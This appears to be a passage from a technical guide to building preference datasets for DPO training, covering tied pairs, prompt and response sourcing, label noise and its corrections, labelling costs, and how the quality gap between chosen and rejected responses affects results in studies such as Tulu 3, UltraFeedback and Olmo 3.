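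Most developers simply leave ties out. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses. Their own method keeps both responses and adds a flag that marks the pair as a win or a tie. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a later extension that allows for ties. In the version by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, with $d$ as the margin between the implicit rewards,

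$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\, \sigma(d - \alpha)\, \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The setting $\alpha$ is the smallest difference that a judge can notice. Chen and colleagues set it to ln 3, which gives two equal responses a 50% chance of a tie. At a margin of 0.6, the model gives a 38% chance that the first response wins, a 47% chance of a tie and a 15% chance that the second wins. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the outcome recorded in the flag. The gradient widens the margin for a win and moves it back towards zero for a tie. The team also tested a second model, by Davidson, which works similarly.

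For their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly better translation as chosen, reduced performance at nearly every distance from the reference model and kept the policy closer to that model. The same happened with Reddit summaries, where about 15% of the pairs were ties. With the tie flag and the new losses, adding the ties no longer reduced performance, and the policy again stayed closer to the reference model. Keeping ties is therefore more useful for restraining the policy than for improving output.

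None of the loss types listed for TRL's DPO trainer accepts a tie flag. A developer who wants to keep a tie can enter the pair twice, once in each order. The combined DPO loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so the two records train the policy to keep the reference model's probability ratio between the responses.

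## Collecting prompts, responses and labels for an offline set

To build an offline preference set, a developer chooses prompts, obtains at least two responses to each, and has a judge compare them. Each step limits the next. The judge can only choose between the responses collected, and careful labels can't make up for prompts that differ from what users will ask.

### Prompts

The best prompts are a sample of the requests that the finished model will receive. Developers without users of their own mostly draw on public collections. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a general-purpose set from six public collections, which included chats that people had shared online, synthetic instructions and tasks from older language-processing research. Their final model still trailed GPT-3.5 in mathematics and code. They suggest a weak base model and too few prompts of those kinds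 as possible causes.

More prompts on a topic don't always help. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the effect of adding three synthetic sets aimed at instruction following, mathematics and code. The instruction-following set raised both its target score and the average, but the mathematics and code sets failed to improve their target scores and slightly lowered the average. The only reliable way to judge a new prompt source is to compare training with and without it.

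Developers should remove duplicate prompts before they pay for responses. *Tulu 3* enlarged the UltraFeedback dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same responses. The largest version performed about as well as the smallest on average, with slight losses in reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat. Adding new prompts instead raised several scores noticeably. The number of distinct prompts is therefore a better measure of a dataset's size than the number of pairs.

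Test questions also have to be removed, or the model's scores on those tests will mean little. Cui and colleagues searched for any run of 13 words or word pieces that their prompts shared with three test sets, and removed 48 prompts. They had also deliberately included every question from TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The *Tulu 3* team later used a version of the dataset without those questions. Searching for shared runs of words misses paraphrases and translations, and covers only the tests the developer thinks to check.

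Prompts from the SFT stage can be reused. Unseen prompts did slightly better than 100,000 prompts from the same sources that the Tülu model had seen during SFT, but the best mixture contained both.

Nobody has established a minimum number of pairs. Tülu 3's final mixtures hold between 270,000 and 335,000. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of their reward models by roughly the same amount. DPO may behave differently. A developer can estimate whether more pairs would help by training on a quarter, a half and all of a pilot set, and checking whether the scores are still rising.

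### Responses

People can write the responses, but this is the most expensive option and doesn't guarantee the best text. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred their 2022 model to the writers about 57% of the time. Editing a model's response takes less work than writing one. The team let some crowdworkers do this and stored the edited version as better than the original, which gave pairs that differ only where the crowdworker saw a fault.

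A pool of other models can provide responses of widely varying quality, though generating them takes computing time. If the preferred responses always come from one family of models, the policy can lower its loss by copying that family's mannerisms. Cui and colleagues therefore included strong and weak models from the same families, so that similar styles would appear among both good and bad responses. Responses from other models may also state those models' identities. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on turning preference-tuning research into released models, Geng and Lambert (2026) list "My name is ChatGPT / Deepseek / Qwen" among the little-studied problems they met. A text search for such names finds the most obvious cases.

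The third source is the model that DPO is about to train. Collecting its responses takes only sampling time, and the judge gets to rate what the policy actually produces. *Tulu 3* compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response came from its own SFT model, and found that including the SFT model's responses improved the average score. But a model that never solves a certain kind of problem can't supply a good response to it, and the developer has to sample again whenever the SFT model changes.

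Developers can also construct a rejected response. For one subset of their data, the Tülu developers had GPT-4o rewrite instructions that contained several constraints, relaxing one constraint in each. A response to the rewritten instruction breaks the original one, so it can serve as the rejected response without any judge. This produced close to 20,000 pairs, which clearly improved the model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following.

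### Labels and how often they agree

Measured agreement is low for every kind of judge that relies on opinion.

| Judge | Compared with | Agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Anthropic researchers, about 320 comparisons | About 63% | 50% |
| Student annotators | One another, 400 comparisons with ties | 55–58% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | The same students individually | About 60% | 33% |
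| GPT-4 | The majority of three students | 69% | 33% |
| UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters | Human choices in four datasets | 65–74% | 50% |

The first row comes from Bai and colleagues and the others from Cui and colleagues. Rows with different chance levels cannot be compared directly, because a judge who can also call a tie has more ways to disagree.

Agreement between two annotators understates how often each is right. If both make independent errors at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 63% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 25% each. Some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste rather than error. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that model groups of annotators with different preferences. These methods need a file that records who gave each label, or at least the annotator's group.

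GPT-4 agreed with individual students slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, so for ordinary chat a good language model is about as useful as one more annotator. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' judgments, but GPT-4 had recorded fewer ties and more losses for the model under test.

A reward model is cheaper to run than a large language model, but its errors partly reflect noise in the human labels it learned from. Judges that read both responses at once can also favour one because of its position. SteamSHP, an older model of this kind, matched the human choice in 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons when the preferred response came first, but in only 39% when it came second. Running both orders and averaging the results removes most of this effect.

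When correctness can be checked, a program can label the responses. It might compare the last number in a solution with the known answer, run code against tests, or compare a response's word count with a limit. Each pair then needs one right response and one wrong one. Checkers make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, but they can catch errors that opinion-based judges miss. The Tülu developers generated more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with checkable constraints, using GPT-4o to choose the better response. Only about 26,000 of the chosen responses satisfied the constraints. In many of the other pairs, perhaps no candidate satisfied them, and GPT-4o may have chosen only the least bad response. Training on the verified subset raised the IFEval score by just one point and slightly lowered the average.

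### Wrong labels in the DPO loss

When a label is wrong, DPO computes its usual loss with the two responses swapped, so the update favours the worse one. The size of that update depends on what the policy has learned from other pairs. Suppose the policy already ranks the two responses correctly, with a margin of 3 between their implicit rewards. A correct label would give the pair a gradient weight of σ(−3), about 0.05, whereas a wrong label gives it a weight of σ(3), about 0.95, which is about 20 times as large. The weight stays high until the policy has memorised the mislabelled pair.

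Even a correct label can mislead, because DPO treats a single vote as if it were unanimous. This problem led to IPO's fixed target. If four out of five judges would prefer response A, a single recorded vote will still favour B one time in five. Similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset partly make up for the missing disagreement, because the policy has to compromise between them. However, a large model trained for several epochs can avoid compromising by fitting each pair separately.

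Repeated votes reduce both problems. If each judge is wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is wrong about 16% of the time and the majority of five about 10%. Keeping the separate votes also records how much the judges disagreed. But the money spent on three votes for one prompt would buy single labels for three prompts. Labelling more prompts is often the better use of that money, because new prompts help and moderate noise does limited damage. It is still worth repeating a few hundred labels to see how noisy the rest are.

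A recorded strength of preference costs almost nothing to collect, and developers can use it to drop weak preferences or to give them less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply each pair's loss by

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are a small annotator model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.1, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.9.

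If the developer has an estimate $\epsilon$ of the share of wrong labels, two simple corrections are available. Label smoothing, or cDPO, mixes the loss for the recorded label with a small amount of the loss for the opposite one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)$$

At an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, this is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so the policy stops short of certainty. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a second correction, rDPO, which subtracts the opposite loss:

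$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. For any single pair, however, it keeps falling as the margin grows, so it corrects the bias but not the overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%, which looks low compared with the 25% implied by the Anthropic figure.

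Experiments with deliberately flipped labels suggest that training tolerates a fair amount of noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, where the labels are random. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), ordinary DPO won 83% of comparisons with a fixed opponent when 10% of labels were flipped and 80% when 30% were flipped, compared with 48% for the SFT model.

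The corrections have a mixed record. In that experiment, the smoothed loss did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level, scoring 73% at 10% noise and 71% at 30%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposed Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of suspect pairs. Its accuracy in ranking pairs fell from 66% with no flipped labels to 59% at 40% noise, while that of cDPO fell from 63% to 55%, so most of Dr. DPO's advantage was present without the added noise. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance on safety data, but that the decline was still noticeable at high noise rates.

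Newer methods try to identify individual wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the policy's own margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or should have been a tie. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a separate weight for each pair. Filtering pairs out is simpler, but *PORT* (2026) warns that it can discard a whole pair when only a few tokens cause the problem.

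Random label flips are a milder test than a bias that judges share, because random flips cancel out over many pairs. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses with links to pages that didn't exist, and no value of $\epsilon$ corrects an error that most judges make in the same direction.

### Anthropic's human comparisons (2022)

Bai and colleagues collected their data through a chat window. A crowdworker wrote a message, picked one of two responses, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response. Anyone who builds DPO pairs from the raw harmlessness choices has to reverse them.

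The data came in three tranches, nearly all with responses from models of 52 billion parameters.

| Tranche | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had a long helpful-assistant prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of usually 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
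| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

About 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers selected workers by reading their conversations, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and did not screen them by agreement. They had workers review one another but found the ratings a poor guide, partly because those who raised difficult topics got lower agreement. The interface recorded the strength of each preference. The researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally.

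Because conversations continued from the chosen response, helpful ones improved as they went on and harmful ones got worse. The harmlessness data therefore contained few examples of a conversation recovering. Bai and colleagues think this explains some of the difficulty in training a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue conversations from the better response.

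### UltraFeedback (2023)

Cui and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4. They gathered 63,967 prompts and, for each one, randomly drew four models from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. To make the responses more varied, they added a randomly selected principle, such as an instruction to be honest, to the system prompt before each response. This produced 255,864 responses.

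GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four features of the request aimed to make the ratings consistent:

- Each aspect had its own request, so GPT-4 didn't have to weigh one against another.
- The request described what each score from 1 to 5 meant.
- All four responses appeared together, which gave GPT-4 a common standard.
- GPT-4 had to write a reason for each score.

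The team averaged each response's scores on the four aspects and compared the averages to form 340,025 pairs. They also had GPT-4 give each response an overall score without seeing the others. They trained one reward model on each kind of score, adding other public data to both. The two models did about equally well on three human-labelled datasets. On a fourth, which neither had seen in training, the model trained on the averaged aspect scores got 65% and the other got 62%.

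### The Tülu 3 mixture (2024)

*Tulu 3* kept this procedure but updated the pool of models, added responses from its own SFT model, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. It released a separate mixture for each of two model sizes.

| Subset | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
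| SFT prompts, one response from the SFT model | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
| SFT prompts, both responses from other models | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat (real user chats), prompts with constraints | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, prompts used in SFT | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
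| Synthetic instruction-following prompts | 19,890 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **271,409** | **334,302** |

The subset with the SFT model's own responses makes up only 7% of the smaller mixture.

The choice of judge mattered little. The team relabelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five language models and trained on each version. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 57.2. Differences this small could easily come from chance. The results suggest that an open model can replace a commercial judge with little loss of quality.

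New responses mattered more. When the developers kept the prompts of three public datasets but regenerated the responses and labels with their own pipeline, the trained models improved. Training on their full mixture instead of UltraFeedback raised the score by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than it. The mixtures they tried for the 8B model all scored between about 60.5 and 62.3, so adjusting the proportions made a difference of less than two points.

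### What has replaced the early datasets

Anthropic's comparisons and UltraFeedback are now mainly useful as benchmarks for new methods, since current models have long surpassed those that wrote the responses. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic soon replaced human comparisons for harmlessness with feedback from a language model, keeping human comparisons only for helpfulness.

In 2025, some developers stopped using a judge to label part of their preference data. Geng and Lambert describe a recipe that replaces Tülu 3's pool of 22 models with two small Qwen models, of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model's response is always the chosen one, so the pairs need no separate labelling. Olmo 3 uses pairs of this kind, and SmolLM3's developers chose a similar design.

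Afzali and colleagues still start from human labels but need fewer of them. They trained models with as few as 125 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels, then used them to label the rest. With the confidence weights given earlier, a larger model trained on these labels did better than one trained only on human labels. This held even when the small model had seen only 20% of the human labels, or about 34,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. The results come from single runs. A reward model did the scoring, so they show closer agreement with that reward model, not with people.

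### A budget for 10,000 pairs

This estimate uses UltraFeedback's average lengths of 185 tokens for a prompt and 305 for a response. The prices are illustrative assumptions, and a developer should replace them with current ones. Bai and colleagues say only that they aimed to pay significantly more than California's minimum wage.

For human labelling, we assume $25 an hour, plus 20% for platform fees and checks, and three minutes per comparison. A prompt and two responses come to about 600 words, which take roughly two and a half minutes to read. For model labelling, we assume $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with 500 tokens of instructions in each request. The judge model writes 100 tokens for each response it scores, or 100 in total when it only picks a winner.

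| Method | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One human vote per pair | 500 hours | $15,000 |
| Three human votes per pair | 1,500 hours | $45,000 |
| Model picks a winner, both orders | 26 million tokens in, 2 million out | $85 |
| Model scores four responses on four aspects | 76 million tokens in, 16 million out | $350 |

Generating the responses at the same token prices adds about $70 for two responses per prompt or $140 for four. The total is about $15,070 with one human vote per pair, or about $490 with UltraFeedback-style scoring.

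Human labels cost more than a judge's even under assumptions less favourable to the judge, though the gap is smaller. At one minute per comparison, a single human vote per pair would cost $5,000, while a judge ten times as expensive would cost $3,500. The gap widens again for specialist subjects. Experts who charge $150 an hour and need ten minutes for each comparison would cost $250,000 before fees.

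Model labelling still needs some human work to check whether the judge agrees with people on these particular prompts. Having three people compare 400 pairs, as Cui and colleagues did, would take 60 hours and cost $1,800, about five times as much as the model's labels. Ties increase the number of comparisons needed for both human and model labelling. If 15% of comparisons are ties and the developer discards them, 10,000 usable pairs require about 11,800 comparisons.

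## Choosing which pairs to train on

Four scored responses to one prompt can form six pairs, and a developer rarely needs all of them. The useful ones might be those with the best chosen response, those with the widest quality gap, or those the model can learn from. Two studies seem to disagree about this. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, improved a model by training it on pairs written entirely by models that were, on average, about as good or worse. Both teams trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

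### The policy that a dataset defines

Pan and colleagues work out which policy has the lowest DPO loss on a given dataset, whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ the share of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the best policy is

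$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take two responses, $a$ and $b$. Independent draws produce the pair "$a$ over $b$" with probability $\pi_c(a)\pi_r(b)$ and the reverse with probability $\pi_c(b)\pi_r(a)$. The odds in favour of $a$ are therefore $\pi_c(a)/\pi_r(a)$ divided by $\pi_c(b)/\pi_r(b)$. The loss is lowest when the policy implies the same odds as the data. The policy's log-odds are beta times the difference in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between $a$ and $b$, so setting them equal to the log-odds in the data gives the formula.

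Here it is for a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen / rejected | Best policy, beta 1 | Best policy, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.99999 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

At a beta of 1, the three products are 0.5 × 3, 0.3 × 1 and 0.2 × 0.2, and dividing each by their sum of 1.84 gives the probabilities. At a beta of 0.1, the ratios are raised to the tenth power, and A gets nearly all the probability even though it supplied only 60% of the chosen responses. B loses probability even though it was chosen as often as it was rejected. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

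The formula also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, but independence is the assumption most datasets break. Suppose a judge compares A with B many times and prefers A in 80% of cases. A then makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. With equal reference probabilities and a beta of 1, the formula makes A 16 times as probable as B, but at the true optimum for these labels A is only 4 times as probable. The chosen and rejected responses aren't independent because B is rejected whenever A is chosen. Independence is much more plausible when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one.

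Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. Their proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. Even under that assumption, the result isn't strictly true of probabilities, because they have to add up to one. Suppose B is missing from the data in the example, and an update multiplies A's weight by $e$ and divides C's by $e$. B's weight stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

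In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so one update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. DPO can therefore improve answers to questions outside the dataset, but likelihood displacement can also shift probability to responses that no judge has seen. The theorem still supports the weaker claim that the loss contains no direct signal for good responses of a kind the dataset lacks, so any improvement there depends on generalisation. Even a response in the dataset gains probability only if the policy underestimates how often it beats the responses it is paired with.

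### Changing one side of the pair

To test the effect of each side of a pair separately, Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They ranked the responses by reward model score and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained on pairs from fixed positions in this ranking, for two epochs at a beta of 0.1, and averaged three runs. The last column below is the mean of the trained models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test in which a language model compares two models' answers, with a correction for length.

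| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one added 2.9 points, although it changed the reward score by more. Averaged over the five tests, the gains were 4.4 and 2.3 points, so improving the chosen response still mattered more, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly four.

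Scores on GSM8K and IFEval both fall slightly when the chosen responses go from low to medium quality, so the improvement from better chosen responses isn't quite universal across the benchmarks, although Pan and colleagues describe it that way. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the chosen response again had the larger effect on AlpacaEval 2, but training on any version of the data lowered the IFEval score below the SFT model's.

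Raising the quality of the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one also widens the gap. To separate the two effects, the team built sets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0. In a second comparison, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. By contrast, when the gap stayed at about 3.5 and the average reward of the chosen responses rose by 2.2, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 8.7 points. None of these sets had an average gap close to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how small the gap can be before training stops working.

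The team also considered a loop in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy writes the rejected ones. They prove that, for small values of beta, DPO in this loop behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Early in training, every pair has a gradient weight of about a half. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to one, so mainly the push towards the chosen response remains. On the UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for further SFT on the same chosen responses.

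In a final experiment, the team mixed in responses from the SFT model. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the model wrote eight responses, and the team paired the highest-scoring one with the existing chosen response. The higher-scoring of the two became the new chosen response. With 10% of the pairs replaced in a dataset with the best chosen responses, the trained model's score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 80.8 to 82.2 on GSM8K, but fell from 58.6 to 56.7 on TruthfulQA. Replacing 20% did no better.

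With weaker chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose much less, from 25.8 to 27.7. Even this probably overstates the gain, because 25.8 is the score for the low-over-worst set. The mixed data's listed average quality matches that of the medium-over-worst set, which scored 26.7 without any on-policy text.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even when it wouldn't benefit from imitating either. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

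A controlled experiment makes the effect easier to see. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. The team trained it on responses with fewer sections than that:

| Training | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two examples, and far past both. The result also shows the risk of the method, because a response with 81 headings is useless and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

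The effect on general quality was smaller. The team had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, paired its answers with those of a 3B model from the same family, and trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the score fell to 63.2.

Their main experiment tested the small-model recipe from the previous section, with Qwen 2.5 3B responses as chosen and 1.5B responses as rejected. They kept the Tülu 3 prompts and removed duplicates, which left 264,806 pairs. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

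| Preference data for the Tülu 3 8B SFT model | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

Cheap pairs therefore matched a dataset that had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels alone. Model size was also a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "larger model wins" on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on those labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also raised the score of a second model, the 7B SFT version of OLMo 2, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

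In some subjects, the chosen responses were stronger than the averages suggest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 and the Tülu SFT model 31.2, so the SFT model's rise to 42.6 after DPO could come partly from better examples. IFEval gives clearer evidence of learning from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, because DPO raised the SFT model's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the Qwen model scores only 64.0.

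The team then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped, but only until their source was about as good as the model being trained.

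Two pairings, with the 72B model's responses chosen over the 32B model's or the 14B model's, made the trained model worse than the SFT model and lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than the model's own.

### Why the difference can be enough

The formula from Pan and colleagues predicts that training on pairs from weaker models can improve a stronger one. Suppose a reference model gives a good, a mediocre and a bad response probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chosen responces come from a weaker model with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rejected ones come from an even weaker model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are 2, 1 and 0.5. At a beta of 1, the best policy gives the good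 response a probability of 0.77, which is higher than in any of the three models.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless interpret their formula to mean that the quality of the chosen responses limits the result. They support this with the case where beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. The reference probabilities then cancel, and the best policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. With weaker rejected responses or a smaller beta, the policy can improve on the chosen ones.

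Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a single direction in space. A student and two teachers each have a direction, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training can improve the student if

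$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left-hand side doesn't require either teacher to be better than the student. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left-hand side is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is typically about 0.01. The team's proof guarantees improvement for at least 90% of such teacher pairs.

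Language models' errors are less likely to be random, since the models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's output. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, and even in that setting training must stop before the student learns the teachers' mistakes.

Pairs that improve a model overall can also make it worse in one area. The best Qwen pairing cut the trained model's average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model learned this weakness from the pairs. The original Tülu 3 pairs also reduced resistance, to 79.1, which suggests that the shared prompts were partly responsible.

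### Olmo 3 and the trouble with a single pair of models

The makers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adopted delta learning on a larger scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two versions of its preference data:

| Set | Purpose | Prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci Think DPO | Reasoning models | The three best-performing prompt mixtures from the Instruct experiments | Reasoning traces from a stronger and a weaker Qwen 3 model |
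| Dolci Instruct DPO | Direct answers without a trace | A tested mixture that includes multi-turn conversations | Delta pairs combined with pairs labelled by a language model, plus adjustments to encourage short answers |

For the reasoning set, the stronger model was Qwen3 32B and the weaker one was Qwen3 0.6B. The team first tested prompt mixtures on ordinary answers because experiments with long traces needed much more compute. They trained for one epoch and tuned the number of pairs, since stopping early gave better results.

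Ettinger and colleagues report that scores rose at all three stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). They also found that delta pairs and pairs labelled by a judge each brought gains that the other didn't. The rise at the DPO stage shows that the recipe was useful for Olmo 3, but doesn't separate the effect of the quality gap from the effects of the prompts and training settings.

Other developers had to change their training to benefit from the same data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Ordinary DPO on the 7B version of Dolci Think made this model less accurate than its SFT version. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which has no separate experts. When the developers turned off the two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, DPO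 improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. A poor result after DPO therefore doesn't always mean that the pairs are bad.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that models gained less from preference data when a single pair of models wrote all the responses. They took a preference set built for the 1B version of OLMo 2, with responses from many models and labels from a language-model judge, and regenerated both responses to each prompt with a single pair of models. The original data raised the SFT model's average on four tests from 38.8 to 43.6. The average after training on the new data was 38.6 across several pairs of generators. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a single pair than from the original data.

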